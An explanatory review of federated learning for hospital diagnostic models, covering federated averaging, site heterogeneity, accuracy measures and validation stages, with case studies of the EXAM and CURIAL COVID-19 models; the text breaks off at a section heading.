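# Federated and swarm learning for diagnosis across hospitals: what deployments have shown and what assurance requires

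## Training one model across many hospitals, and what must be shown before patients rely on it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay at several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only a model update (the changed parameters, or the gradients used to compute them) to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a global model that every site can use. In swarm learning, a form of federated learning without a permanent server, the sites exchange updates as peers and a blockchain coordinates them. The name "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper on training models on mobile phones without collecting what people typed or photographed.

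Hospitals have since taken up the method for diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and for risk models, which estimate the chance of a later event such as death or a need for oxygen. Many medical papers only simulate it by splitting an existing dataset into pretend hospitals. *Federated learning in healthcare* (2026) reviews the gap between these simulations and working systems. Even a model trained across twenty real hospitals may be tested only on old records. The team may also test it on new patients as they arrive, and clinicians may or may not ever act on its output.

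### Why hospitals need each other's records, and seldom pool them

A single hospital often has too few cases to train an accurate model. The United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). Those cases are spread across many hospitals and cancer types, so for a rare tumour, perhaps no hospital sees enough patients.

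Training images need to be varied as well as numerous, because scanners differ by manufacturer, hospitals follow different imaging protocols, and operators have their own habits. A model trained on one hospital's images is exposed only to that hospital's scanners, protocols and operators.

The obvious remedy is to copy everyone's records to one place. Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025) write in *Federated Learning* that doing this with medical images requires ethical agreements, data management, and anonymisation that goes beyond deleting names. A head scan, for example, may need its face masked, which alters the raw data. Ellrott and colleagues add that the institutions need contracts with each other, that one host has to pay for storage and computing, and that a breach of the single store would expose everyone's records.

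Federated learning avoids copying patient records into one place, but it still requires contracts, security reviews and work to make the records comparable. It also gives up some advantages of a pooled dataset, where an analyst can look for systematic differences between hospitals and mix patients from different hospitals in each training step.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, from the same Google paper. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers; one of the small image networks in that paper had about 1.7 million. With a group of hospitals, each round works as follows.

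1. The server sends the current global model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital runs the model on a batch of its own patients, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this batch by batch, for one or more passes through its records.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameter values back, along with its number of patients.
4. The server averages the values, weighting each hospital by its number of patients.
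5. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

In symbols, step 4 is

w = Σ (n_k / N) w_k

where w_k is the parameter value from hospital k, n_k is the number of patients there, and N is the total across all hospitals.

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, and their values for one parameter after local training are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The new global value, weighted by patient numbers, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.68. The smallest hospital has little effect on the average. If its value had been 0.9 instead of 0.2, the average would have risen only to 0.75, and if it had not taken part, the average would have been about 0.73.

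The weighting counts every patient equally, wherever they were treated. If F_k(w) is the model's average error at hospital k, which has n_k of the N patients, the average error over all patients is f(w) = Σ (n_k / N) F_k(w). In the special case where each hospital takes exactly one training step using all its records, its updated model is w_k = w − η∇F_k(w), where ∇F_k is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η is the step size. The weighted average of these models is w − η∇f(w), the same result as one step of training on the pooled records.

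But taking one step per round requires very many rounds. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each device take many steps before reporting back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This also breaks the equivalence, because after the first step each site computes its gradient from different parameter values. McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging separately trained neural networks could produce "an arbitrarily bad model". They checked this by training two networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Step 1 of each round gives every site the same starting values.

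Both of those sets of digits were random samples from one collection. Hospitals' patients are nothing of the kind.

### When the hospitals differ

Differences between sites in patients, equipment, disease frequency, recording or labelling are usually called heterogeneity. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems to test a model that predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model, from the electronic health record supplier Epic, is not federated, but a federation would face the kinds of differences found among the four systems. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. At Emory in Atlanta, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency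 department, compared with 38.9% at the University of Michigan. The timing of a routine blood count also varied. The analysis excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory because no result was available in the first hour.

If these four trained one model together, local training at Emory would favour signs that a patient is already septic on arrival, while local training at Michigan would give more weight to signs of decline over days on a ward. Some parameters would need to rise for one hospital and fall for the other, and the average may suit neither. In the worked example, if all three hospitals had started the round at 0.5, training at the smallest would have lowered the parameter by 0.3 and training at the largest would have raised it by 0.4. The average moves towards the largest hospital's value, and in the next round training at the smallest lowers it again. With more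 local training between averages, the hospitals' models can drift further apart.

Rare events are a separate problem. Ellrott and colleagues note that if each hospital has seen a complication only once or twice, there is no way to gather those cases into a group large enough to learn from. They warn that accuracy may not improve even as more sites join.

There are three common responses. The first is to add a proximal term, a penalty in local training that grows as the local model moves away from the global one. The FedProx method steadies training this way, according to *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a scoping review from August 2026. The second is to use site-specific layers, so that each hospital keeps part of the network to itself and shares the rest. The third is fine-tuning, in which a hospital trains the finished model a little further on its own records, as all four health systems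 did with Epic's model.

Plain federated averaging is still commonly used across every type of imaging that Ciupek and colleagues reviewed. When hospitals keep their own layers or fine-tune, they no longer run the same model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Most models produce a score or a probability, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the hospital acts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

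AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a decision threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Nearly every study of federated learning in medicine gives a measure like this as its headline result, so its limitations matter.

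The main property that AUROC does not measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies that follow. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Surgeons often use a 10% risk as the threshold for more extensive surgery. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold, however likely her cancer. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC above which a model can be called "useful".

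Calibration is a particular worry for a shared model. If most of the training patients came from hospitals where a disease is common, the model will tend to overstate the risk at hospitals where the disease is rare, unless its inputs capture why the rates differ.

The sepsis results show that a single figure gives little basis for judging a model. Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

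| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among analysed encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but a flagged patient there is less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because so few of MetroHealth's patients have it. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, while Michigan must lower it to 14 to reach the same sensitivity. Some of this variation may come from fine-tuning, since each system ran its own version, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the model without it. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to switch the model on has to look at its own results.

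### From old records to patient care

Evidence about a medical model builds up in stages, and each stage can expose failures that the one before it could not.

The first is an internal test, in which developers set aside some of their records, often about a fifth, and test the model on those. In a federation every hospital can do this, so the result may cover dozens of hospitals on several continents. It is still an internal test, because the model has trained on other patients from the same wards and scanners.

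The next test uses data from a later period at the same hospitals, and can reveal changes in practice, equipment or the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues count this as external validation. For federated models, it is more useful to reserve the term for tests on patients from a site that took no part in training, because any hospital that adopts a shared model without having joined the federation is such a site.

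The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the standard cautionary example. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it, and its AUROC in later external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (March 2026) found lower and more variable AUROCs across the company's models than the company had reported. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (June 2026), found that of 75 studies that used AI to predict outcomes in intensive-care sepsis, 27 included external validation and only three had any prospective evidence.

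The next step is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients as they arrive but clinicians do not see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a model that predicts from infants' ultrasounds which swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, it flagged every kidney and its AUROC was 0.50.

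The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model age and side as inputs raised the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 to 0.92 on a second silent set. Specificity was still only a little over 50%, so the model would have flagged nearly half the kidneys that needed no operation.

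The broken version harmed no infants because it was running silently. Such a fault is a concern for federations because every hospital exports images in its own way. It could ruin the model's performance at one small site while the average across all sites looked fine.

Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also prevents the alerts from distorting the measurement of its accuracy. Wong and colleagues collected their data prospectively, but the model was live and clinicians were receiving its alerts. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition, making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues argue that the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change and the older model had already been sending alerts,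 but they cannot rule it out.

Silent running cannot show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the scores. Showing that requires a trial of the model's effects on care, ideally one that randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model. A model can be accurate without helping patients, or help them despite being less accurate. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists' accuracy on old images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out. A model can also stay accurate while clinicians gradually stop responding to its alerts.

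Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 such trials by 2024, of which 70 had a positive primary result. Few concern products on the market, as far as public records show. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 devices to registered trials, and only three had been tested on a primary outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They found the trials through links in the regulator's summaries and will have missed some, so three is best read as a minimum. But missed links seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between three devices and 1,357.

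Fosset and colleagues object that conventional randomised trials suit these models poorly because a trial takes years, and the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time it ends. The objection applies strongly to federated models, since each new hospital or further round of training produces a new version. This is a reason to change how trials are designed rather than to skip them. Fosset and colleagues propose adaptive designs in which an updated model enters as a new arm, and they still include a randomised trial for new or high-risk models.

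### Assurance, and what to ask of each case

Assurance is the planned, systematic work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues interviewed two makers of medical AI, one with a tool for reading mammograms and the other with a model that predicts emergency care. Both companies mostly inferred that a model was safe if its performance figures were good enough, and one required an AUROC above 0.80. Laher and colleagues caution that such figures support a safety claim only when the maker relates them to the wider system of care, including what a wrong answer leads to and for which patients. For example, a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall both count as errors but cause very different harm.

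Federated learning raises questions that are less pressing, or do not arise, for a model from a single hospital. Five of them apply to every deployment.

- *Does the model work at this hospital?* An average over all sites cannot answer this, least of all for a small one. The hospital needs its own figures for calibration and for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the shortage of such local evidence a major gap in knowledge.
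- *Can it leak data?* The records stay put, but the updates travel, and an update can reveal something about the patients behind it.
- *Can one site damage it?* A site might send manipulated updates or false labels. It might also make an honest mistake, and Ellrott and colleagues point out that ordinary differences between hospitals' data can have effects similar to an attack.
- *Who may use the records?* Training on a record is a use of it, even if the record never leaves the building, so the hospital needs permission for that use.
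- *Who answers for it?* With one developer and one dataset, responsibility is fairly easy to trace. In a federation, the people who built the model may never have seen most of the data, and the hospital where it fails may have contributed a tenth of the training or none. Ellrott and colleagues want a written agreement before training starts that covers who reports a fault, how the partners would roll the model back, and which rights and duties outlast a site's departure.

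## EXAM: predicting oxygen needs in COVID-19 patients at 20 hospitals

EXAM (electronic medical record chest X-ray AI model) is a federated model that estimates how much breathing support a patient with suspected COVID-19 will receive over the next one to three days. Twenty institutions on four continents, most of them hospitals, trained it between August and October 2020. The chipmaker NVIDIA organised the study, and *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

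EXAM was an early demonstration that hospitals under different regulators could train a shared model within months during an emergency. Ciupek and colleagues still list it first among the few real clinical federations in their review. All the published evidence of its accuracy comes from past patients' records.

### The Boston model that EXAM grew out of

EXAM is a retrained version of CORISK, a model from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In the spring of 2020, emergency doctors had to decide which patients could go home and which needed a ward bed or intensive care, often before a virus test came back. Buch, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, trained CORISK on records from two of the group's emergency departments and tested it on three others. Its AUROC for predicting ventilation or death within 24 hours was 0.95.

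Buch and colleagues also compared CORISK with doctors' choices about intensive care, counting a choice as correct if it matched whether the patient was on a ventilator within 72 hours. The doctors had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 96.6%. With its threshold set to give the same sensitivity, CORISK had a specificity of 95.3%. They call the model superior in their abstract and similar in their discussion, and "similar" fits these numbers better.

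All five departments used much the same record system and protocols, so a good result at one was weak evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals elsewhere. Federated learning offered a way to add data from other hospitals' patients.

### Inputs and outcome score

For each patient, EXAM takes age, vital signs such as oxygen saturation and breathing rate, a dozen laboratory values, one chest X-ray and the oxygen device the patient is already using in the emergency department. It uses the first measurements taken there and does not use the virus test.

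The outcome is the most intensive support the patient received, converted to a number:

| Support received | Score |
|---|---|
| None (room air) | 0 |
| Low-flow oxygen, for example through a nasal tube | 0.25 |
| High-flow oxygen or ventilation without a breathing tube | 0.50 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.75 |
| Death | 1 |

Each patient has one score for the first 24 hours and another for the first 72. Someone who needs a nasal tube on the first day and a ventilator on the third has scores of 0.25 and 0.75.

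EXAM predicts both numbers. Its output is a position on this scale, not a probability, so a prediction of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of any outcome. The even spacing is also a choice, and it makes the step from room air to a nasal tube count as much as the step from a ventilator to death.

### How the sites trained it together

The model uses an image network, already trained on a large collection of chest X-rays, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. A second network combines those numbers with values from the patient's record, such as blood tests and vital signs. The sites trained only the second network, so federated training did not change how the model reads X-rays. Dayan and colleagues found that the model did best with the image network frozen, because some of its layers depend on the statistics of the images passing through them and become unstable when sites differ.

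Training used federated averaging for 200 rounds, with one pass through the local records in each. *Federated and distributed learning applications for electronic health records* (2023) reports 16,148 cases in total, with between 24 and 2,994 at each site. With weighting by size, the largest site supplied almost a fifth of each average and the smallest about 0.15%. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) mention in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, an earlier version of the EXAM paper, that slow or broken internet connections sometimes kept a site's update out of a round.

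The sites did not make their records uniform first. Each site estimated missing values from its own patients' data, but if it had never recorded a measurement, it entered the Boston average for every patient. Every site also rescaled its values using Boston's means and spreads. Five of the 20 sites, including the largest, belonged to Boston's Mass General Brigham, so the group influenced the model through this preprocessing as well as through its weight when the sites' models were averaged.

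### The gain over local models, and the 38%

Each site set aside a random fifth of its cases for testing. AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so Dayan and colleagues calculated it separately for any oxygen support, for high-flow oxygen or more, and for ventilation or death, then averaged the three values. The 24-hour comparison excludes two sites, one because it had only 72-hour outcomes and the other because all its patients stayed on room air.

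| Average AUROC | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Local models on their own site's patients | 0.795 | 0.760 |
| Local models across sites | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Global model across sites | 0.920 | 0.899 |

The reported 16% improvement at 24 hours and 38% gain in "generalisability" are both relative. The first is a rise from 0.795 to 0.920, or 12.5 percentage points, and the second is a rise from 0.667 to 0.920, or 25.3 percentage points.

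The 38% figure compares local models tested at hospitals that played no part in their training with a global model tested on new patients from hospitals that had helped to train it. The global model's 0.920 is therefore an internal result. The comparison shows that a model trained at one hospital often performs poorly at others, but it does not measure how well EXAM performs at hospitals outside its training group.

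The averages also weight every site equally, so the small sites have a large influence on them. At the largest site, the local model had an AUROC of 0.910 and the global model 0.938. At the smallest, the local model scored 0.542, barely better than chance, and the global model scored 0.875. Those two scores come from about five patients, a fifth of the site's 24 cases, so they could easily have been different.

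Instead of joining a federation, a small hospital could realistically borrow a model from a larger one. Dayan and colleagues compared these options at one small site, using 70 test patients and outcomes at 72 hours. For predicting ventilation or death, the site's own model had an AUROC of 0.874, the five Boston models averaged 0.875, and the global model reached 0.970. For the two milder outcomes, the global model gained about five points. This is better evidence for federation than the 38% figure, but it comes from one site, where only 12 of the 70 patients were ventilated or died.

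Dayan's team had no pooled model for comparison, so nobody knows how much accuracy EXAM lost by keeping records at each hospital. The benefit of federation over local training also depends on the type of model. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) found that, across 21 Brazilian hospitals, federation raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Part of EXAM's advantage over local models may therefore reflect how poorly a neural network learns from a few hundred patients.

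### The test at Cooley Dickinson Hospital

The team then ran the finished model, without retraining, on patients from three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. The largest group was 840 patients from Cooley Dickinson Hospital, 244 of them with confirmed COVID-19. Within 24 hours, 22 were on a ventilator or had died.

The paper's headline sensitivity of 0.950 and specificity of 0.882 come from a slightly smaller count of 818 patients and 20 events. EXAM flagged 19 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 94 of the other 798. About one in six flagged patients (19 of 113) went on to be ventilated or die. The sensitivity is uncertain with so few events, and a 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The other two hospitals add little evidence, since Martha's Vineyard had four events, all of which EXAM flagged, and Nantucket had none in the first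 24 hours.

Some of those events may have been easy to predict. In the CORISK data, 233 patients were already on a ventilator in the emergency department, and 506 received ventilation in the following 24 hours. If most of the 233 stayed on it, they make up nearly half of the cases to be predicted. The device in use on arrival was one of CORISK's most important inputs, and EXAM has it too. Doctors already know who is on a ventilator, so the useful figure would be the accuracy among patients not yet on one, but the published results do not separate them out.

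None of the three test hospitals supplied training data, but all are in the same state as the five Boston training sites and under the same ethics board. A hospital in a country outside the federation would have been a harder test. CORISK, trained in only two emergency departments, had an AUROC of 0.95 for ventilation or death at three unseen Boston sites, and EXAM's was 0.956 at Cooley Dickinson. The comparison is rough because the patients differ. Dayan and colleagues give no result at Cooley Dickinson for a model trained only on the Boston sites, which would have shown what the other 15 institutions added.

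Missing data is a more practical worry. When Buch's team tried to fit CORISK into the clinical workflow, the model could not run for some patients because they lacked an X-ray or key measurements. Of the 11,060 patients in their study, 4,004 had no X-ray. EXAM's study included only patients with an X-ray and at least five of the requested record values, so its accuracy figures leave out everyone else. Missing values seem to have caused trouble even among the included patients. At Cooley Dickinson, EXAM failed to predict ventilation or death within 72 hours for only two patients. Both had gaps in their records, and one had moved during the X-ray.

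Dayan and colleagues write that a standard calibration check is not possible for this kind of outcome. They instead calculate how far apart the treatment groups' average scores are, which is another measure of discrimination. They could have come closer to what a hospital needs by checking how many patients with scores of, say, 0.6 to 0.7 ended up on a ventilator.

### Sending a quarter of each update

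To limit what updates might reveal about patients, the team tested sending only part of each one. After each round of local training, a site ranked its parameter changes by size and sent only the largest. The global model performed about as well with 25% of the changes as with all of them.

Dayan and colleagues describe this as a differential privacy technique, but it does not meet the usual definition. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, usually achieved by adding noise, on how much one person's data can affect what is released. Dropping the small changes sets no such limit, and the large ones may be the most revealing. The team mentions adding random noise as a possible variation but reports no test of it, and no attempt to reconstruct a patient's data from the reduced updates. Their experiment shows that partial sharing reduces accuracy only slightly, but not whether it protects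 patients' privacy.

### Oxygen given and oxygen needed

EXAM's training labels record the oxygen doctors gave each patient. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat this as the oxygen the patient needed, and that early in the pandemic many patients received high-flow oxygen as a precaution.

Two hospitals that admit identical patients can label them differently because their treatment policies differ. One might put patients on a ventilator early, which gives a label of 0.75, while the other might keep them on high-flow oxygen for as long as it can, which gives a label of 0.50. Federated averaging pulls the model towards a compromise between the two policies. At the second hospital, the model will then tend to overstate how much support patients go on to receive, and it cannot distinguish a sicker patient from a more cautious doctor. A shortage of ventilators would instead make the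 labels too low.

A high AUROC does not rule this out, because each site's test labels come from the same doctors and policy as its training labels. It shows that the model ranks patients much as the local doctors treated them. Such a ranking could still help a hospital plan its oxygen supply, beds and equipment, but it is weaker support for deciding what one patient should get. Death is the only label that does not simply record a treatment choice, but the results combine it with ventilation.

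Using the model could make the problem worse. If a high score leads a doctor to start high-flow oxygen early, the score will then appear correct in the patient's record. Sepsis alerts can have a similar effect by prompting the orders that are used to define sepsis.

Treatment policy also changes over time. The training cases run from the start of the pandemic to September 2020 and the external test cases to February 2021, before most people had been vaccinated. The CORISK study gives a small indication of how quickly conditions can change. Buch's team trained a version of its model on data from March and April 2020 and tested it on three successive periods in May, during which the share of patients with COVID-19 fell from 33% to 13%. Performance remained good but was slightly lower in the last period. Dayan and colleagues planned to study the effect of such changes on their model, and hoped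 that the variety of their sites had reduced it. Variety across hospitals in 2020 is a poor substitute for data from later years, when immunity, variants and treatment had all changed.

### What happened after 2020

NVIDIA put the trained model online for research use at the end of October 2020. When the paper appeared in September 2021, no regulator had approved EXAM, and the authors stated that it was for research only. NVIDIA's *Medical AI Needs Federated Learning, So Will Every Industry* announced the same month that Mass General Brigham planned to deploy it "in the near future". The hospital group was also preparing prospective studies with Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, the NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre (BRC) in England and Rhino Health, which Dayan had co-founded that year. NIHR Cambridge BRC's *World first for AI and machine learning to treat Covid patients worldwide*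 (2021) confirms the plan for prospective studies. Despite its title, it describes an analysis of past patients and does not report any treatment guided by the model.

No results from those studies appear to be public. There is also no known record that anyone submitted EXAM to a regulator or used it in care, although a trial register or a list of authorised devices could include an entry missing from the research literature. Ciupek and colleagues, who searched the literature up to November 2025, describe only the original training results.

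## CURIAL: a COVID-19 screening test trained inside NHS hospitals

CURIAL is a family of models from the University of Oxford that estimate whether a patient arriving at an emergency department has COVID-19. They use vital signs and routine blood tests, whose results are usually ready within an hour. A laboratory PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, typically took 12 to 24 hours, so hospitals had to decide where to put patients before the result arrived. A model that ruled out infection early could free isolation beds and keep uninfected patients away from infected ones.

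The first versions of CURIAL were trained only on Oxford's records. *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing* (Soltan, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated version that three NHS hospital groups trained and a fourth tested. Earlier hospital federations such as EXAM had relied on technical specialists at the sites, but Soltan's team posted each site a small computer with the software already installed.

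### A £45–85 computer at each site

The computer was a Raspberry Pi 4 Model B, a £45–85 circuit board about the size of a bank card. Hospital staff extracted de-identified records to a written specification, copied the file into a folder on the device and clicked an icon to start the program. At the end of the study, the team told the sites to destroy the removable memory cards that had held the records.

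Each device put test names and units into a common format, filled in missing values with the median from its own site's training patients, and rescaled every measurement. It then trained the model locally and sent the parameters to a server on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined them by federated averaging. Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth did this for 150 rounds. Each round took about 30 seconds, so an uninterrupted run would take a little over an hour, but dropped connections forced the team to restart it. Bedfordshire took no part in training and provided the external validation.

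The cheap hardware was enough because the models are tiny. The neural network has 27 inputs and a single layer of ten units, with about 290 parameters in total. The team also trained a logistic regression, which has 28 parameters. Soltan and colleagues expect that models for images or text would need more powerful machines, so the £45–85 price does not apply to a chest X-ray model like EXAM.

The price also excludes most of the work. Soltan and colleagues had to know each hospital's data format in advance to reconcile names and units, and several of them had already handled the raw records for an earlier, centralised study of the same four hospital groups. A new federation would start without that knowledge. The team also had trouble finding the right technical and governance staff at each hospital, and had to choose subgroup analyses beforehand because it could not go back to the records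 later.

Training sent no patient records to the central server. However, NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Researchers develop easy-to-deploy federated learning system that safeguards patient data* (2024) is not quite right in stating that the work took place "without the patient data ever leaving the hospitals' premises". The University of Oxford, not the hospital, ran Oxford's device. Bedfordshire's de-identified extract went to the central server so that the team could check the local evaluation against a central one, and the results matched.

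### The patients and the headline gain

The training sites had data on 130,941 patients, of whom 1,772 had confirmed COVID-19, but the model learned from only about 15,600 of them. For each infected patient, the software picked ten uninfected patients of the same sex and ethnicity and a similar age, which gave about 19,500 in total, and each site held back a fifth of its share for testing. If the sites were weighted by these patient numbers, Oxford contributed 46% of each averaged model, Portsmouth 29% and Birmingham 25%.

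The evaluation covered 32,986 patients admitted at Oxford, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire during the second wave, between November 2020 and March 2021, of whom 3,549 were infected. Soltan and colleagues call these groups "temporally prospective" because the patients were admitted after those used for training. But according to Soltan's conference speaker profile, *Dr Andrew Soltan*, the federation ran in 2022, so the evaluation used existing records.

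| AUROC in the second wave | Local model | Global model | Global model after site tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Oxford | 0.574 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Neural network, Portsmouth | 0.622 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Neural network, Bedfordshire | – | 0.917 | – |
| Logistic regression, Oxford | 0.685 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| Logistic regression, Portsmouth | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression, Bedfordshire | – | 0.878 | – |

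The paper reports that federation improved the neural network by 27.6%. Unlike EXAM's 38%, this figure is a difference in percentage points, averaged from gains of 29.8 at Oxford and 25.4 at Portsmouth. Logistic regression gained 13.9 points. Site tuning, the study's version of fine-tuning, added less than one point at each site.

Birmingham has no second-wave result. Its only figures come from the held-back fifth of its training data, which the software also used to decide when to stop local training, so they probably overstate the model's performance.

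### Why the local networks did so badly

An AUROC of 0.574 is only slightly better than chance. At its chosen threshold, Oxford's local network caught 83% of infected patients but also flagged 79% of uninfected patients. If this were the best Oxford could do with its own records, the case for joining a federation would be very strong.

Earlier work by the same group shows that a model trained on Oxford's records alone could do much better. In *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained that model, CURIAL-Lab, on records that included 701 infected patients. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. CURIAL-Lab's AUROC was 0.878 on Oxford's second-wave patients and 0.881 at Bedfordshire.

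The choice of XGBoost does not explain the difference. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained neural networks with a single hidden layer at the same four hospital groups, and the one trained only at Oxford also reached 0.878. The study's design was close to that of the federated study, with training on uninfected patients from before the pandemic and infected patients from the first wave, and testing on the second wave. The Oxford network had fewer infected patients to learn from, so a shortage of Oxford patients cannot be the main reason for 0.574. It also did not use oxygen readings. Yang and colleagues did search for good training settings, and they rescaled the test patients' values differently.

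The most likely reason is that the local networks had too little training. *Scalable federated learning for emergency care using low cost microcomputing* (Soltan, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the federated study, gives the local models a maximum of 50 passes through the records. The federated network could make up to 50 passes in each of 150 rounds, or 7,500 in all, at the same very small step size, and its second-wave performance kept rising for 75 to 100 rounds. The logistic regression results also suggest too little training, since about 650 infected Oxford patients should be plenty for a model with 28 parameters, yet the local version reached only 0.685. Training Oxford's local network for as long as the federated one would settle the question, but the published results don't include that comparison.

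The older CURIAL-Lab model is a fairer comparison. The federated network did no better than CURIAL-Lab at Oxford (0.872 against 0.878). At Bedfordshire it scored 0.917 (95% CI 0.893–0.942) against 0.881 (0.851–0.912), which may be a real improvement, but the confidence intervals overlap. Soltan and colleagues report no direct statistical test between the two models, although both models ran on nearly the same patients.

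Yang and colleagues also trained a pooled model on records from all four hospital groups. On average, single-hospital models used unchanged at the other hospitals had a higher AUROC than the pooled model at three of the four groups and a similar one at Birmingham. Adding hospitals therefore seems to do little to improve the ranking of patients for this task. Federation was still useful because the three hospital groups matched the centralised test without gathering their training records in one place.

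### Negatives from before the pandemic

The team took all the uninfected patients in the training data from hospital visits before December 2019, because those patients could not have had the virus. During the first wave, many patients went untested and PCR missed some infections, so a "negative" patient from April 2020 might well have been infected.

The drawback is that the infected and uninfected patients came to hospital in different years, so anything else that changed between those years can help a model separate them. The mix of people coming to emergency departments changed in 2020, and a laboratory might have replaced an analyser or changed how it reported results.

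The preprint's summary statistics suggest such a change at Birmingham. Before the pandemic, the middle half of patients there had counts of basophils, a type of white blood cell, between 0.0 and 0.1 billion per litre, which suggests the records kept one decimal place. Among infected patients in 2020 the range was 0.01 to 0.03, which requires two decimal places. A count of 0.04 would be recorded as 0.0 before the pandemic and 0.04 in 2020. A model trained on such data could learn a link between basophils and infection that partly reflects rounding.

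These shortcuts cannot inflate the second-wave results, because infected and uninfected patients in that evaluation came from the same months. They more likely lowered those results, since whatever the model learned about 2019 was useless by then. They could inflate the Birmingham figures, because the held-back patients there have the same split between years as the training patients. Federation may weaken the shortcuts, because a reporting change at one hospital is unlikely to occur in the same form at the other two, so averaging would reduce its influence. That could explain part of the gain over the local models, but nobody has measured it.

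The test patients came from the second wave, in the winter of 2020–21, when influenza was rare in Britain, so the results also give little idea of how often the model would mistake flu for COVID-19 in an ordinary winter.

### One threshold from three hospitals

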